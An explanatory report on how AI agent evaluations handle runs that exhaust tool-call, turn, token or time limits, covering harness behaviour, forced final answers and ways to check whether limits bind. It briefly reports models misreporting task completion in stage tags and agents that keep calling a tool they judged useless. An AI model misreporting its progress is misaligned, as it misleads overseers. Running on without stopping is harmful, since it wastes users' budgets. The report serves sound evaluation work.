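# AI agent evaluations: runs that use up their tool-call limit without submitting an answer

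## What happens when an agent reaches its tool-call limit

An AI agent evaluation tests how well a language model carries out a task when it can take actions such as searching documents, running commands and editing files. A program called the harness sends the model its prompts, executes the actions the model requests, enforces limits on the work and collects the answer for grading. Some runs reach one of those limits before the agent submits an answer. The evaluator then has to decide what to grade, if anything, and how to count the run, so the published score reflects that decision as well as the agent's work.

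### A run from question to submission

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in cybersecurity tests, the agent gets a Linux machine and has to find a flag, a string of the form picoCTF{...}. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains an open-source harness called Inspect. *ReAct Agent*, a page of the Inspect documentation, describes an agent for this exercise that has a command shell, a text editor and a special tool named submit().

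In an example run, the harness sends the task, and the model responds by requesting a command that lists the files. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then requests the contents of one file, which include an encoded string. It requests another command to decode the string and calls submit() with the result. This ends the loop, and a scorer checks whether the agent's output contains the correct flag.

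A tool call is a request by the model for the harness to run something. A turn is one model generation, which may contain no tool calls, one or several. The run above took four turns with one call each. The flag was a voluntary submission, which is an answer that the agent chooses to submit before it reaches any limit. A limit is the most tool calls, turns, messages, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money that the evaluator allows for one run. A capped run is one that reaches a limit before the agent makes a voluntary submission.

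Other harnesses detect the end of a run differently. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. Thirteen rely on a signal from the model, such as a turn without a tool call, a call to a finishing tool or an agreed phrase in the text. Three leave the decision to framework code, and one could not be classified from its documentation. Several frameworks also have a hard cap on iterations or budget, which Wang and colleagues class as a backstop and "not evidence of task completion".

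### Why evaluators set limits

The first reason is that agents get stuck. AISI's *Setting Limits* points out that a model may keep working on a task it has no realistic chance of completing. A command may also hang forever. The basic loop doesn't prevent this, because whether it exits depends on what the model writes.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly operations without an effective bound. An analyzer flagged 74 such loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (under 1% of the total). In one, the program kept calling the model for as long as the model requested web searches, and added every exchange to the message history, with no cap on calls or time. The study counted only faults visible in the code, so it excluded agents that repeat a useless search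 inside a correctly written loop, which an evaluator is more likely to encounter.

Long runs are also disproportionately expensive, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 10-turn run processes about 110,000 tokens in total and a 50-turn run about 2.55 million, roughly 23 times as many, though providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the cost.

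The limit also affects comparisons between agents. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on 3D scenes, includes scores for the same runs at nominal budgets from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the smallest budget to the largest, and the ranking of the agent configurations changed with the budget. Scores from agents with different limits are therefore not directly comparable. A common limit fixes this, but it favors whichever agents do best at the chosen budget.

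### What a limit counts

In Inspect, a turn limit counts model generations, while a message limit counts every message in the conversation, including the instructions and each tool result. A token limit covers input and output together unless the evaluator restricts it to output, and a cost limit converts tokens into dollars. Time limits can measure either clock time or working time, which excludes periods such as the wait for an overloaded model provider. AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, the reference for these functions, lists no limit on tool calls, so an evaluator who wants one has to write it as a custom limit.

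Other benchmarks do count calls, but their counting rules differ. *R^3-Bench* (2026) sets one budget for a whole set of contest problems. Each executed action uses one unit, however many turns the agent takes. Commands for switching between problems use no units, and an agent that has used up its budget may still finalize its answers.

Which agent reaches a limit can depend on the unit the limit counts. Suppose two agents need the same 50 searches before they can answer, but one requests five per turn and the other requests one at a time. Each conversation starts with two messages, the system prompt and the question, and each turn adds one message from the model and one for each tool result.

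| After 50 searches | Five searches per turn | One search per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 50 | 50 |
| Turns | 10 | 50 |
| Messages | 62 | 102 |

A limit of 50 tool calls affects an agent that searches one query at a time and an agent that batches its searches equally. A limit of 30 turns stops the single-search agent with about 20 searches still to do, while the batching agent has used a third of its turns. Similarly, a limit of 80 messages stops the single-search agent after 39 searches, but the batching agent never reaches it.

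When a run also has a time limit, an agent's speed can determine whether it reaches its tool-call limit. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five tools and 300 questions about power-system equipment, with a limit of 50 tool calls or 300 seconds per question, whichever came first. An agent that makes one call at a time can use all 50 only if each call, including the generation that requests it, takes six seconds or less on average. At 15 seconds per call, time runs out after 20 calls, so the agent never reaches the call limit.

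The same mismatch occurs between agent programs. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compares several of them on one fixed model and keeps each program's native loop. Nanobot and Hermes both stop after 300 seconds, or earlier if they reach their limits of 30 and 50 iterations. To use all its iterations, nanobot can average at most ten seconds on each, and Hermes six. A third program, Agent-Zero, has 1,200 seconds.

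### What Inspect does at a limit

Inspect enforces most of its limits at fixed points in the loop. It checks tokens and cost whenever the agent calls the model, and turns whenever the model completes a generation. It checks the message count before each model call, stopping the run if the conversation has already reached the limit, and again when the conversation changes, stopping the run only if the count has exceeded the limit. It checks working time periodically. When the clock-time limit runs out, Inspect cancels the running code at the next point where that code pauses to wait for something.

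A run can exceed its limit when the harness checks usage only between steps. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, documents this for its own harness, which checks tokens, time and tool calls before each model call and after each tool has run, so one long call can take the run past its budget before the next check. The stopping point can also change between versions of the same harness. According to AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since version 0.3.277 of 6 October 2026 Inspect refuses a model call before sending it if the run has already reached its token or cost limit, even when usage exactly equals the limit. A declared limit may also not be enforced at all. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, a work on provable limits on agents, report that a check of their own work found six such limits.

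Inspect treats reaching a limit as an early exit, not an error. The code raises an exception internally, but the harness catches it, ends the run and passes the run to the scorer. If a run breaks, Inspect records an error and can run the item again. The evaluator chooses the limit as a condition of the test, so an agent that reaches it has had its full allowance, and a rerun would amount to a second attempt.

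When an agent reaches its tool-call limit without submitting an answer, the scorer receives whatever output exists. That may be only the model's last message, such as a plan to open another file, and AISI notes that such runs nearly always score as incorrect. The exceptions are presumably runs where the last message happens to mention the flag and the scorer accepts the flag anywhere in the output.

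A log may record that a limit was reached even though the run itself didn't reach its own limit. An evaluator can also set a limit on a helper agent that the main agent uses as a tool. When the helper reaches that limit, the main model gets a message saying so and the run continues.

A model cannot end Inspect's standard loop just by not calling tools. If a turn contains no tool call, the harness by default replies with a message urging the model to proceed to the next step, or to call submit() if it has completed the task. AISI explains that models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it, so ending the loop at such a turn would cut off a run in progress. When Wang and colleagues tested a loop that hands over control at any turn without a tool call, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote text when it should have acted. Inspect's loop also ends at a turn without a tool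 call if the submit tool is disabled.

A model that writes its answer as ordinary text and never calls submit() gets the same urging message each time, and each exchange uses up a turn and two messages. The run can end as a capped run even though the right answer is in the conversation.

By default, the agent also stops when the conversation fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. This may happen before the agent reaches any configured limit. The evaluator can have the harness drop old messages instead, but the conversation may then stay below a message limit indefinitely, so AISI suggests considering a time or token limit as well.

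### The available fallbacks

A fallback is whatever the harness or evaluator does to get something to grade from a run that has reached its limit. Inspect defaults to a hard stop, where the run ends and the scorer grades the output as it is. With a forced answer, the harness switches off the tools and requires the agent to answer from the evidence it has already collected, as in Wang and colleagues' power-system benchmark. Answer recovery gets an answer from the stored transcript after the run has ended. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) uses it for search agents that reached their step limit without answering. Auto-submission grades the files or code changes that exist when the run stops, as *GateTruth* does when an agent is over budget.

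### What a missing answer can mean

An agent may fail to answer because it cannot do the task, because it was on the right path but too slow, because it finished the work and kept going, or because it was waiting on a harness that had stopped responding. With a hard stop, all of these runs usually score zero. *PAST-Bench* gives zero both to episodes that time out and to episodes that crash, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the score.

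*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on forecasts about research, such as which of four papers would collect the most citations, under limits of up to 50 messages. Of 1,759 runs analyzed, 504 (28.7%) hit the limit before finishing. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the logs and assigned a main cause to nearly all of these 504 runs. It attributed 183 to looping, 145 to an exhausted budget, 100 to a budget exhausted through looping, 22 to tool or environment errors and 6 to missing data.

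Looping therefore played a part in more than half of the unfinished runs. A single model made these judgments, though, and "exhausted budget" still covers both agents that were one step from the answer and agents that would never have found it. Most of the models did considerably better with a higher limit, which suggests that a fair number of the agents failed to answer because they were slow.

Evidence on agents that finish a task but don't stop is less direct. Wang and colleagues had models tag their messages to a simulated customer with the current stage of the task. Three recent models tagged the stage correctly at 74 to 100% of checkpoints in the middle of a task, but at only 48 to 64% of checkpoints after the task was complete. This shows that these models often misreport completion, but it is only weak evidence of how often they would keep working, because tagging a message is different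 from calling submit().

Harness faults are easier to document because developers log their fixes. Some outside agents connected to Inspect, AISI's harness, used to stall after a single turn when the model called a tool. Version 0.3.264, released on 16 September 2026, fixed this. Inspect also used to score runs as completed when something else had cut them off. Since a fix nine days later, it has recorded them as errors.

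That later release also made several of Inspect's built-in scorers attach the reason "no_response" to an empty output, without changing the score. The label distinguishes an empty output from a wrong answer, but a capped run does not get it if the last message says what the agent will search for next, because that output is not empty. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, guidance for a collection of tests built on the harness, recommends storing the exit reason, duration and length of interaction with each result. Those fields are enough to count the capped runs, but the evaluator has to read the transcript to tell whether an agent was slow or stuck. The transcript logs the task instruction, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes transcripts as a growing supplement to the institute's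 outcome statistics.

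## Setting the limit and checking whether it binds

A limit binds when a higher one would have changed the results. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the run logs by checking how many runs reached the limit, whether run lengths cluster there, and whether the success rate was still rising at the limit.

### Signs in the run logs

A limit that no run reaches almost certainly doesn't bind. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) allowed 40 turns for tasks that a reference solution completes in about 6 to 8 steps. Claude never used more than 9 turns, and GPT-4.1 never used more than 28.

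At the other extreme, 215 of the 450 conversations in *DuplexWorld* (2026) ended at the step limit. It tests voice agents that guide a walker to a destination, and only about a dozen walkers went to the wrong place. Nearly every failed run ended too soon, so the zeros in the results are lower bounds on what the agents can do. One system, Nova 2 Sonic, also hit a session cap set by its provider, Amazon Bedrock, which an evaluator who checks only the harness settings would miss.

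The scores of runs that reach the limit can be used to calculate the most that a higher limit could add to the average score. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) covers 40 runs of an AI research agent. Three reached the step limit, with scores of 1.0, 0.833 and 0.667. The run that scored 1.0 had finished the research and was still in its verification rounds. If a higher limit had given all three runs full marks, the average over the 40 runs would have risen by 1.25 points. The same calculation for *DuplexWorld* gives a rise of up to 48 points.

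A histogram of run lengths can also show whether the limit binds. The counts usually thin out toward the longer runs, but a binding limit produces a spike because every run that would have continued past it stops there. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that delegates web searches to subagents, each limited to 50 turns. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the subagents' turn counts have a pronounced peak at exactly 50. Counting only the main agent's turns would miss this peak.

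In the same study, the main agent usually took 3 to 5 turns on BrowseComp questions that it answered correctly. For questions that it got wrong, the distribution of turns has a second peak at around 20 to 30. Harder questions take longer and also go wrong more often, so this pattern would appear even if every additional turn helped. It therefore doesn't show that the later turns are wasted.

The third sign is a success rate that is still rising at the limit. To check for it, an evaluator can use finished runs to plot success against the limit. *OfficeTown* (2026), a study of agents that do office work, counts each run as zero until the turn at which it ended and as its final score from then on. One set of long runs therefore gives the score under every smaller limit.

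This method assumes that the agent would behave the same way under the smaller limit. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a study of agent memory, applies several budgets to the same completed runs because stating a different budget in the prompt each time would also change the agent's behavior. The curve also assumes that a run ends at the limit without a final request for an answer. If the harness would demand an answer at that point, some of the runs counted as zero would have scored.

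The alternative is to run the agent again under each limit. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, compares limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. When the limit rose from 5 to 10, success rose and errors from hitting the limit fell sharply. Neither changed much when the limit rose from 10 to 15, and *EpiBench* attributes the remaining failures to poor use of evidence. That is plausible, though 10 to 15 is a narrow range in which to look for further gains.

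Scores also vary by chance between runs at the same limits. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the model nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 of 30 problems in its first run at the standard limits, which made higher limits look useful. It then solved 27 in each of two more runs at the same limits. Across 18 runs of the problem set under various limits, 59 of the model's 71 misses were attempts that a limit had stopped, so the limits mattered. But a single run at each setting would have given a badly wrong estimate of the effect of changing them.

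### What larger budgets add

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measured such curves on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in which the agent was told whether each answer it submitted was correct and five in which it was not. Earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks covered ten models, some of which were also in the main experiment, for a total of 12 models. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced older turns with a summary so that the context window would not act as a second limit.

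The budgets ran from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, roughly 10 to 1,000 times typical published defaults. For Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), this is true only relative to the smallest published budgets, since some published tests already allow many millions of tokens. The gains below are measured from the top of the published range. The last column, calculated for this report, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, so that gains from a threefold increase can be compared with gains from a 600-fold increase.

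| Benchmark | Published budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
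| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench appears barely affected by budget in the fourth column but strongly affected in the fifth, because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the published one. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the agent was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it was not. The lower figure is the better guide for an ordinary evaluation.

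To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They call growth weak if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase, or less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. The test is strict, and on small benchmarks chance can decide the result. FrontierMath had 12 tasks, and each model had 60 runs per condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points.

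Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. The study's rank correlation between release date and score at the largest budget was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.87 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.07 on HealthBench. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model outscored every older one. On the first three benchmarks, newer models also improved faster with each additional token once they had begun to succeed. A limit that was generous for last year's models can therefore hide part of the progress since then. Most benchmarks had only six models, though, so the exact correlations don't mean much.

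McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may appear to plateau because of a turn cap or a timeout, so a flat curve doesn't prove that more work would be useless. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro cap runs at 50 to 250 turns, and by McFadyen and colleagues' conversions, agents had used roughly 473,000 tokens on average by turn 50. An evaluator who raised the token budget to 30 million but kept a 50-turn cap would see the curve go flat at around half a million tokens.

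The study's harness ended a run when a second model judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent. On HealthBench, this rule ended every run in the condition without feedback before the run used up its tokens. The flat curve there shows that the models had stopped offering new answers under this procedure, but a different procedure might have elicited more.

### Keeping an answer on file

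In most harnesses, submitting an answer ends the run, so an unsure agent has a reason to keep working and may reach the limit without submitting. McFadyen and colleagues let the agent submit up to 999 times. In the condition without feedback, the agent received a message that its answer had been saved and that it could refine the answer or try a different approach. If the budget then ran out, there was already an answer to grade. Some evaluations of FrontierMath instead force a submission at the end of the run.

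The safeguard doesn't help if the agent never submits, and it changes what the score measures. The study counted a run as correct if any of its submissions was correct. Averaged over both conditions, this raised scores by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first submission, and much of that gain is credit for extra attempts.

An evaluator who wants only the safeguard can withhold feedback and grade the last submission. When the study graded the first or last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, but did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The lower scores seem fair, since a user who receives one answer would also get the worse one.

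### Limits that affect some models more than others

The same limit can matter for one model and not for another. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) gave models research-level mathematics problems with a limit of 300,000 tokens for the main question, and the harness reported their token usage to them after every turn. GPT-5.2 exceeded the limit in 9% of runs, while the other models almost never did.

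A bug in the harness made the difference larger by counting the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's models twice, so some runs ended at about 150,000 to 185,000 actual tokens. Among the graded answers, this affected 11 of 48 from GPT-5.2 (23%), 5 of 39 from GPT-5.4 (13%) and 1 of 61 from GPT-5 (2%). These shares are not directly comparable with the 9%, which covers all runs and may use a different token count.

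GPT-5.4 completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems and GPT-5.2 32%. Some of that gap may come from the early stops, but only rerunning the affected problems would show how much. An average across all models would have hidden the problem, so evaluators should calculate the share of capped runs for each model separately.

### Agents that do not stop

If a large share of runs reach the tool-call limit, that suggests the limit is too low, but some agents would use up any number of calls. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool that they could break on purpose. The agent had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. When broken, the tool returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The researchers asked the agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful.

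The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most of the agents kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them unprompted. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

When Zhang and colleagues told the agents their budget, the small open models began submitting answers, but mostly on the last action allowed. When the budget was doubled to 16 actions, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth and made about twice as many tool calls, but did not succeed more often. Because these runs end with a submitted answer, the share of runs that use up the limit without answering can be low even when the limit determines how long the agent works. A histogram of actions per run would still show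 the runs clustered at the limit.

A rule in the harness did work. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, it could only answer. With this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success across six patterns of tool failure rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and the stopping point stayed the same when the budget doubled. The threshold of five suited sources that recovered after three failures at most, and an agent whose source took longer to recover could give up too early. Most of the agents were also small by current standards. Claude Sonnet 5 did partly base its decision to stop on the evidence, but it still exhausted its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have applied.

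An evaluator can test whether the limit binds by raising it and checking whether the score rises. If runs get longer but the score doesn't change, the agent has trouble stopping, and a higher limit won't fix that.

### Choosing a limit

How tight the limit should be depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Users pay for tool calls and wait for results, so an agent that needs 200 calls for a task that another completes in 20 is worse for them even if both succeed. A tight limit captures that difference. A loose limit is most justified in safety testing, where the goal is to find out what a model can do at all, because a well-funded attacker wouldn't stop at a million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both small and large budgets are informative, since the small-budget results indicate what people with few resources could achieve.

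The two aims can favor different agents. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, one trained version of the model in *OfficeTown* reaches a higher final score but needs more turns to reach a score of 50. Loose limits also cost more, especially with agents that don't stop when they should. A sensible default is to run with a loose limit and read the results for tighter limits off the curve. But if an agent will be told its budget in actual use, the evaluator should test it under that budget.

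Evaluators often can't copy a published limit because none is given. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn cap. On a shared leaderboard, evaluators have to use the leaderboard's limits. When a company submitted results with altered timeouts, Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the company's score with a footnote, explaining that more time makes the tasks easier.

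In other cases a pilot can settle the question:

1. Pick a sample that includes every type of task. In *SceneActBench*, going from 10 to 150 steps added 51.3 points on average to camera tasks, while scores on articulated objects changed by between −3.0 and +6.1.
2. Run every model on it at least three times, with a limit far above the expected need and no mention of the budget in the prompt unless the real test will include one.
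3. Raise all other limits until they only catch runaway runs. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) treats spending and clock time this way and reports what ended its runs: 54% of its shorter experiments stopped at the iteration cap and 46% on reaching their target.
4. Draw the success curve for each model and read some of the capped runs to see whether the agent was making progress.
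5. Fix the limit before the main evaluation begins.

Suppose a pilot with 40 tasks and three runs per task allows 400 tool calls, and two agents produce these results:

| Successes out of 120 runs | Within 50 calls | Within 100 calls | Within 200 calls | Within 400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 54 | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| Agent B | 30 | 54 | 72 | 75 |

Agent A leads by 5 points at 100 calls, but agent B leads by 9 at 200. An evaluator who wants to measure what the agents can do with enough calls could set the limit at 200, which loses only three of B's successes, or keep it at 400 if those three matter. If the evaluator knows that users will not pay for more than 100 calls, they should set the limit at 100 and publish the curve alongside the score.

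Terminal-Bench took much the same approach for version 4.0. The maintainers first ran the tasks with a generous time limit, then set a flat eight-hour timeout that frontier models rarely or never reach. However, they noticed that Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it, so the check is worth repeating whenever a new model is added to the comparison.

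## Forcing a final answer with tools switched off

Some runs reach the tool-call limit however carefully the evaluator sets it. The harness can then force a final answer by giving the model one more turn without tools, which can recover answers that a hard stop would lose.

### The procedure step by step

```
while no limit is reached and the reserve is intact:
    reply = model(conversation, all tools)
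    if reply contains a valid submission:
        return grade(reply), label "voluntary"
    add reply and tool results to conversation

record which limit was reached
answer any pending tool request with "not run: limit reached"
add the final message to conversation
repeat up to max_attempts times:
    reply = model(conversation, submit tool only)
    if reply is valid:
        return grade(reply), label "forced"
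    add reply and validation error to conversation
return score 0, label "no valid answer"
```

The harness first records that the run reached its tool-call limit, because otherwise a forced answer looks like a voluntary one in the log. It then has to make sure the model can continue the conversation. If the model's last message requested a search that the harness won't run, the request has no result, and some model providers reject conversations like this. The harness can fix this by adding a short placeholder result.

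A model may also request several calls at once when only one remains. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents on predicting which of two companies would have higher revenue growth. Its harness rejects a whole group of calls if the group would take the run past the 64-call limit.

The harness can switch the tools off by leaving them out of the next request, or by offering only the submit tool and requiring the model to call it. The final message should make clear that the model will get no more evidence and what form the answer must take. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) does not specify the form and uses only the message "Please give your final answer now."

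The required answer format can determine whether the procedure works. Ye's harness first asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash for either a valid submission or a line reading exactly "FINAL: A" or "FINAL: B", and it rejected seven of the first 12 runs. Ye then offered only a submit tool with a single field, which had to contain A or B, and started again. None of the 96 new runs failed. Qwen3.8-27B had failed in one of 240 runs with the text version. Comparing the two models on that version and scoring failures as wrong would have counted DeepSeek's formatting errors as poor forecasting.

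If the reply is invalid, the harness can return the validation error and ask again. A retry gives the model no new evidence, so allowing one seems fair as long as every model gets it.

### PowerBench in detail

In PowerBench, Wang and colleagues' power-system benchmark, the agent makes one tool call at a time, and failed calls count toward the limit. After 50 calls or 300 seconds, whichever comes first, the harness disables the tools and prompts the model to return its best answer immediately. The answer must be JSON that matches a schema listing the fields required for that question.

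While the tools are still on, a model that returns malformed JSON is shown the validation error and the schema and gets one chance to correct it. It gets no such chance after the final message, which puts forced answers at a disadvantage for any model that often makes formatting errors. The main score requires valid JSON with every field correct. A secondary score gives credit for each correct field, so an incomplete answer can still earn some.

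The log has separate flags for reaching the call limit and the time limit, and neither flag affects the grade. A forced answer that matches the reference counts as correct. Wang and colleagues publish no rates for the call limit. They do give time-limit rates for four models on the 150 multi-device questions, in which the agent has to analyze and compare three to five devices. Combining these with the share of valid answers gives the following picture:

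| Model | Runs that reached the time limit | Valid answers in all 150 runs | Valid answers in the runs that reached the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31 | 150 | 31 of 31 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | 145 | 122 to 127 of 127 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 85 | 71 to 85 of 136 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 106 | 80 | 36 to 80 of 106 |

The last column contains ranges because the published figures don't show which runs both finished in time and gave a valid answer. The lower end of each range assumes that every run that finished in time gave a valid answer.

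Across all nine models in the benchmark, the share of valid answers on these questions ranged from 53% to 100%. The limit cannot explain all the invalid answers. Qwen3.8-Max ran out of time on 85% of the questions and still returned valid JSON almost every time. Llama-4-Maverick gave invalid answers to 31% of the questions, but its relative efficiency score implies an average of only about 5.7 tool calls per question, so at most 11% of its runs can have reached 50 calls.

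The effect of the time limit on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to judge. At least 51 of its 65 invalid answers came from runs that had reached the limit, but 91% of all its runs reached it, so this is no evidence that the limit caused the invalid answers. Its answers were valid more often on the two single-device task types (83% and 91%), for which Wang and colleagues give no time-limit rates. An evaluator with the logs could settle this by comparing the validity of forced and voluntary answers for each model.

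A valid answer may also be wrong. Qwen3.8-Max answered no multi-device question completely correctly, so forcing a final answer mostly replaced its missing answers with wrong ones, and its main score would have been zero with or without forcing.

The time limit cuts off the model's tools but doesn't end the run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average run on these questions lasted about 490 seconds, 190 more than the limit. Some of the extra time may come from a request that was already in progress when time ran out, and some comes from the final turn, in which the model can reason at length about its evidence.

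The share of runs that reach the time limit can also shift between batches. Wang and colleagues ran 60 of the multi-device questions four times, each time with a different number of devices in the searchable files. GPT-5.6-Sol reached the time limit in 42% of runs with 200 devices and in 22% with all 761, while its share of fully correct answers rose from 32% to 50%. More files should not make an agent faster. The 761-device runs came from the main experiment, which may have used a slightly different version of the model, and the speed of the provider's servers may also have differed. Evaluators who use a time limit should therefore check how often runs reach it in every batch.

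### How other evaluators arrange the last turn

The research organization Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with two token limits. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its page on the hardest problems, a model that reaches 660,000 tokens must call the submission tool in its next message. At 1,000,000 tokens the conversation ends, with or without an answer. Epoch AI's prompt explains both limits in advance, including that the forced submission stage does not guarantee an answer. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the same rules for the other problems.

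*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 turns to find formulas that describe scientific data. On turn 30 the harness accepts only a formula. If it cannot parse the reply, the model gets one retry. If that also fails, the run scores zero and still counts toward the average. Across 14 models, the share of runs that produced an executable formula ranged from 90.3% to 99.2%. The remaining runs include some where the formula crashed, so even for the worst model, fewer than 10% of runs ended without a formula.

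Some tasks let the agent test candidate answers as it goes. In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), an agent works to improve the input to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. The agent submits proposals, receives AlphaFold's confidence score for each resulting structure, and then nominates one proposal. When the exploration budget runs out, the harness disables analysis and new proposals, and reserves up to two turns for a summary and the nomination.

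The agent can nominate only a proposal it has already submitted, so it cannot choose an untested idea at the last minute. It always has something to nominate, because the first proposal is always AlphaFold's standard input. But the last turn also depends on how well the agent judges its own work. In Huang and colleagues' study, weaker models found formulas as good as those of the leading models and then submitted worse ones.

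| Study | What triggers the final turn | Chances to answer | Does the final turn count toward the budget? | If no valid answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, power systems | 50 calls or 300 seconds | One | No, but the reported run time includes it | Format error, with possible credit for correct fields |
| Epoch AI, mathematics | 660,000 tokens | A stage that lasts until 1,000,000 tokens | Yes, toward the hard limit | Zero |
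| Huang and colleagues, scientific laws | Turn 30 | One, plus one retry | Yes | Zero |
| Ye, company growth | 18 rounds of calls, or 64 calls | Two | No | Recorded failure, left out of paired comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues, proteins | End of the exploration budget | Up to two turns, including any summary | Yes, in the reported total of model calls | Unsuccessful run |

Ye's rule suits a study of how agents search, because a run without a final choice leaves no choice to compare. But in a benchmark of ability, leaving out such runs would reward models that fail to answer the hardest questions.

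### Keeping room for the last turn

The model cannot give a forced answer if the conversation has already filled the context window, so the harness has to switch off the tools while there is still room for one more tool result, the final message and the answer.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the harness cuts tool results to 15,000 tokens, the model writes at most 5,000 tokens when it requests a tool, and the final message and answer together need 10,000. The harness should stop offering tools once the conversation passes 170,000 tokens. A round that starts at 170,000 could bring the conversation to 190,000, which leaves exactly enough for the last turn. Without a cap on the length of tool results, the evaluator can't calculate this threshold.

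A limit on total tokens needs a larger reserve, because each turn processes the whole conversation again. Epoch AI reserves 340,000 tokens of its published 1,000,000-token limit, which leaves about 660,000 for problem solving. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens and each reprocessing counts in full, a run passes 660,000 tokens on its 26th turn. The next five turns use 54,000 to 62,000 tokens each, and the reserve has no room for a sixth. If the conversation already held 350,000 tokens, the reserve would not have room for even one turn.

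Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, apply a similar check before every model call in a study of program repair. The harness ends the run if

tokens used + expected length of the next input + 512 > limit

where the 512 tokens are room for the reply. There is no forced answer in this study, so the reserve protects an ordinary turn. An evaluator who adds a final turn needs to reserve enough for that turn as well.

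Evaluators also differ on whether to count the final turn toward the limit. Huang and colleagues' limit of 30 turns leaves 29 for work, while *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* gives agents ten turns and then an eleventh without tools. The choice hardly affects the score, but the final turn of a long run can use many tokens. After 50 turns of 2,000 tokens each, it processes about 102,000 tokens, or 4% of the total the run had already processed. It is probably cleanest to leave the final turn out of the working limit but include it in the reported tokens, time and cost.

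### Warning the agent in advance

Epoch AI and Ye tell the agent about the limit at the start. This lets the agent plan, but it may also change how the agent works, and experiments have had mixed results on whether such warnings help.

Nabi and colleagues ran the most careful test, in which agents repaired small faulty programs. After each attempt, the harness reported how many hidden tests the program had passed. The main comparison covered 136 tasks with four runs each, under a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some agents received a sentence stating the budget, while others received a placebo sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

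| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No budget limit, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Limit, neutral sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit, budget sentence | 57.9% |

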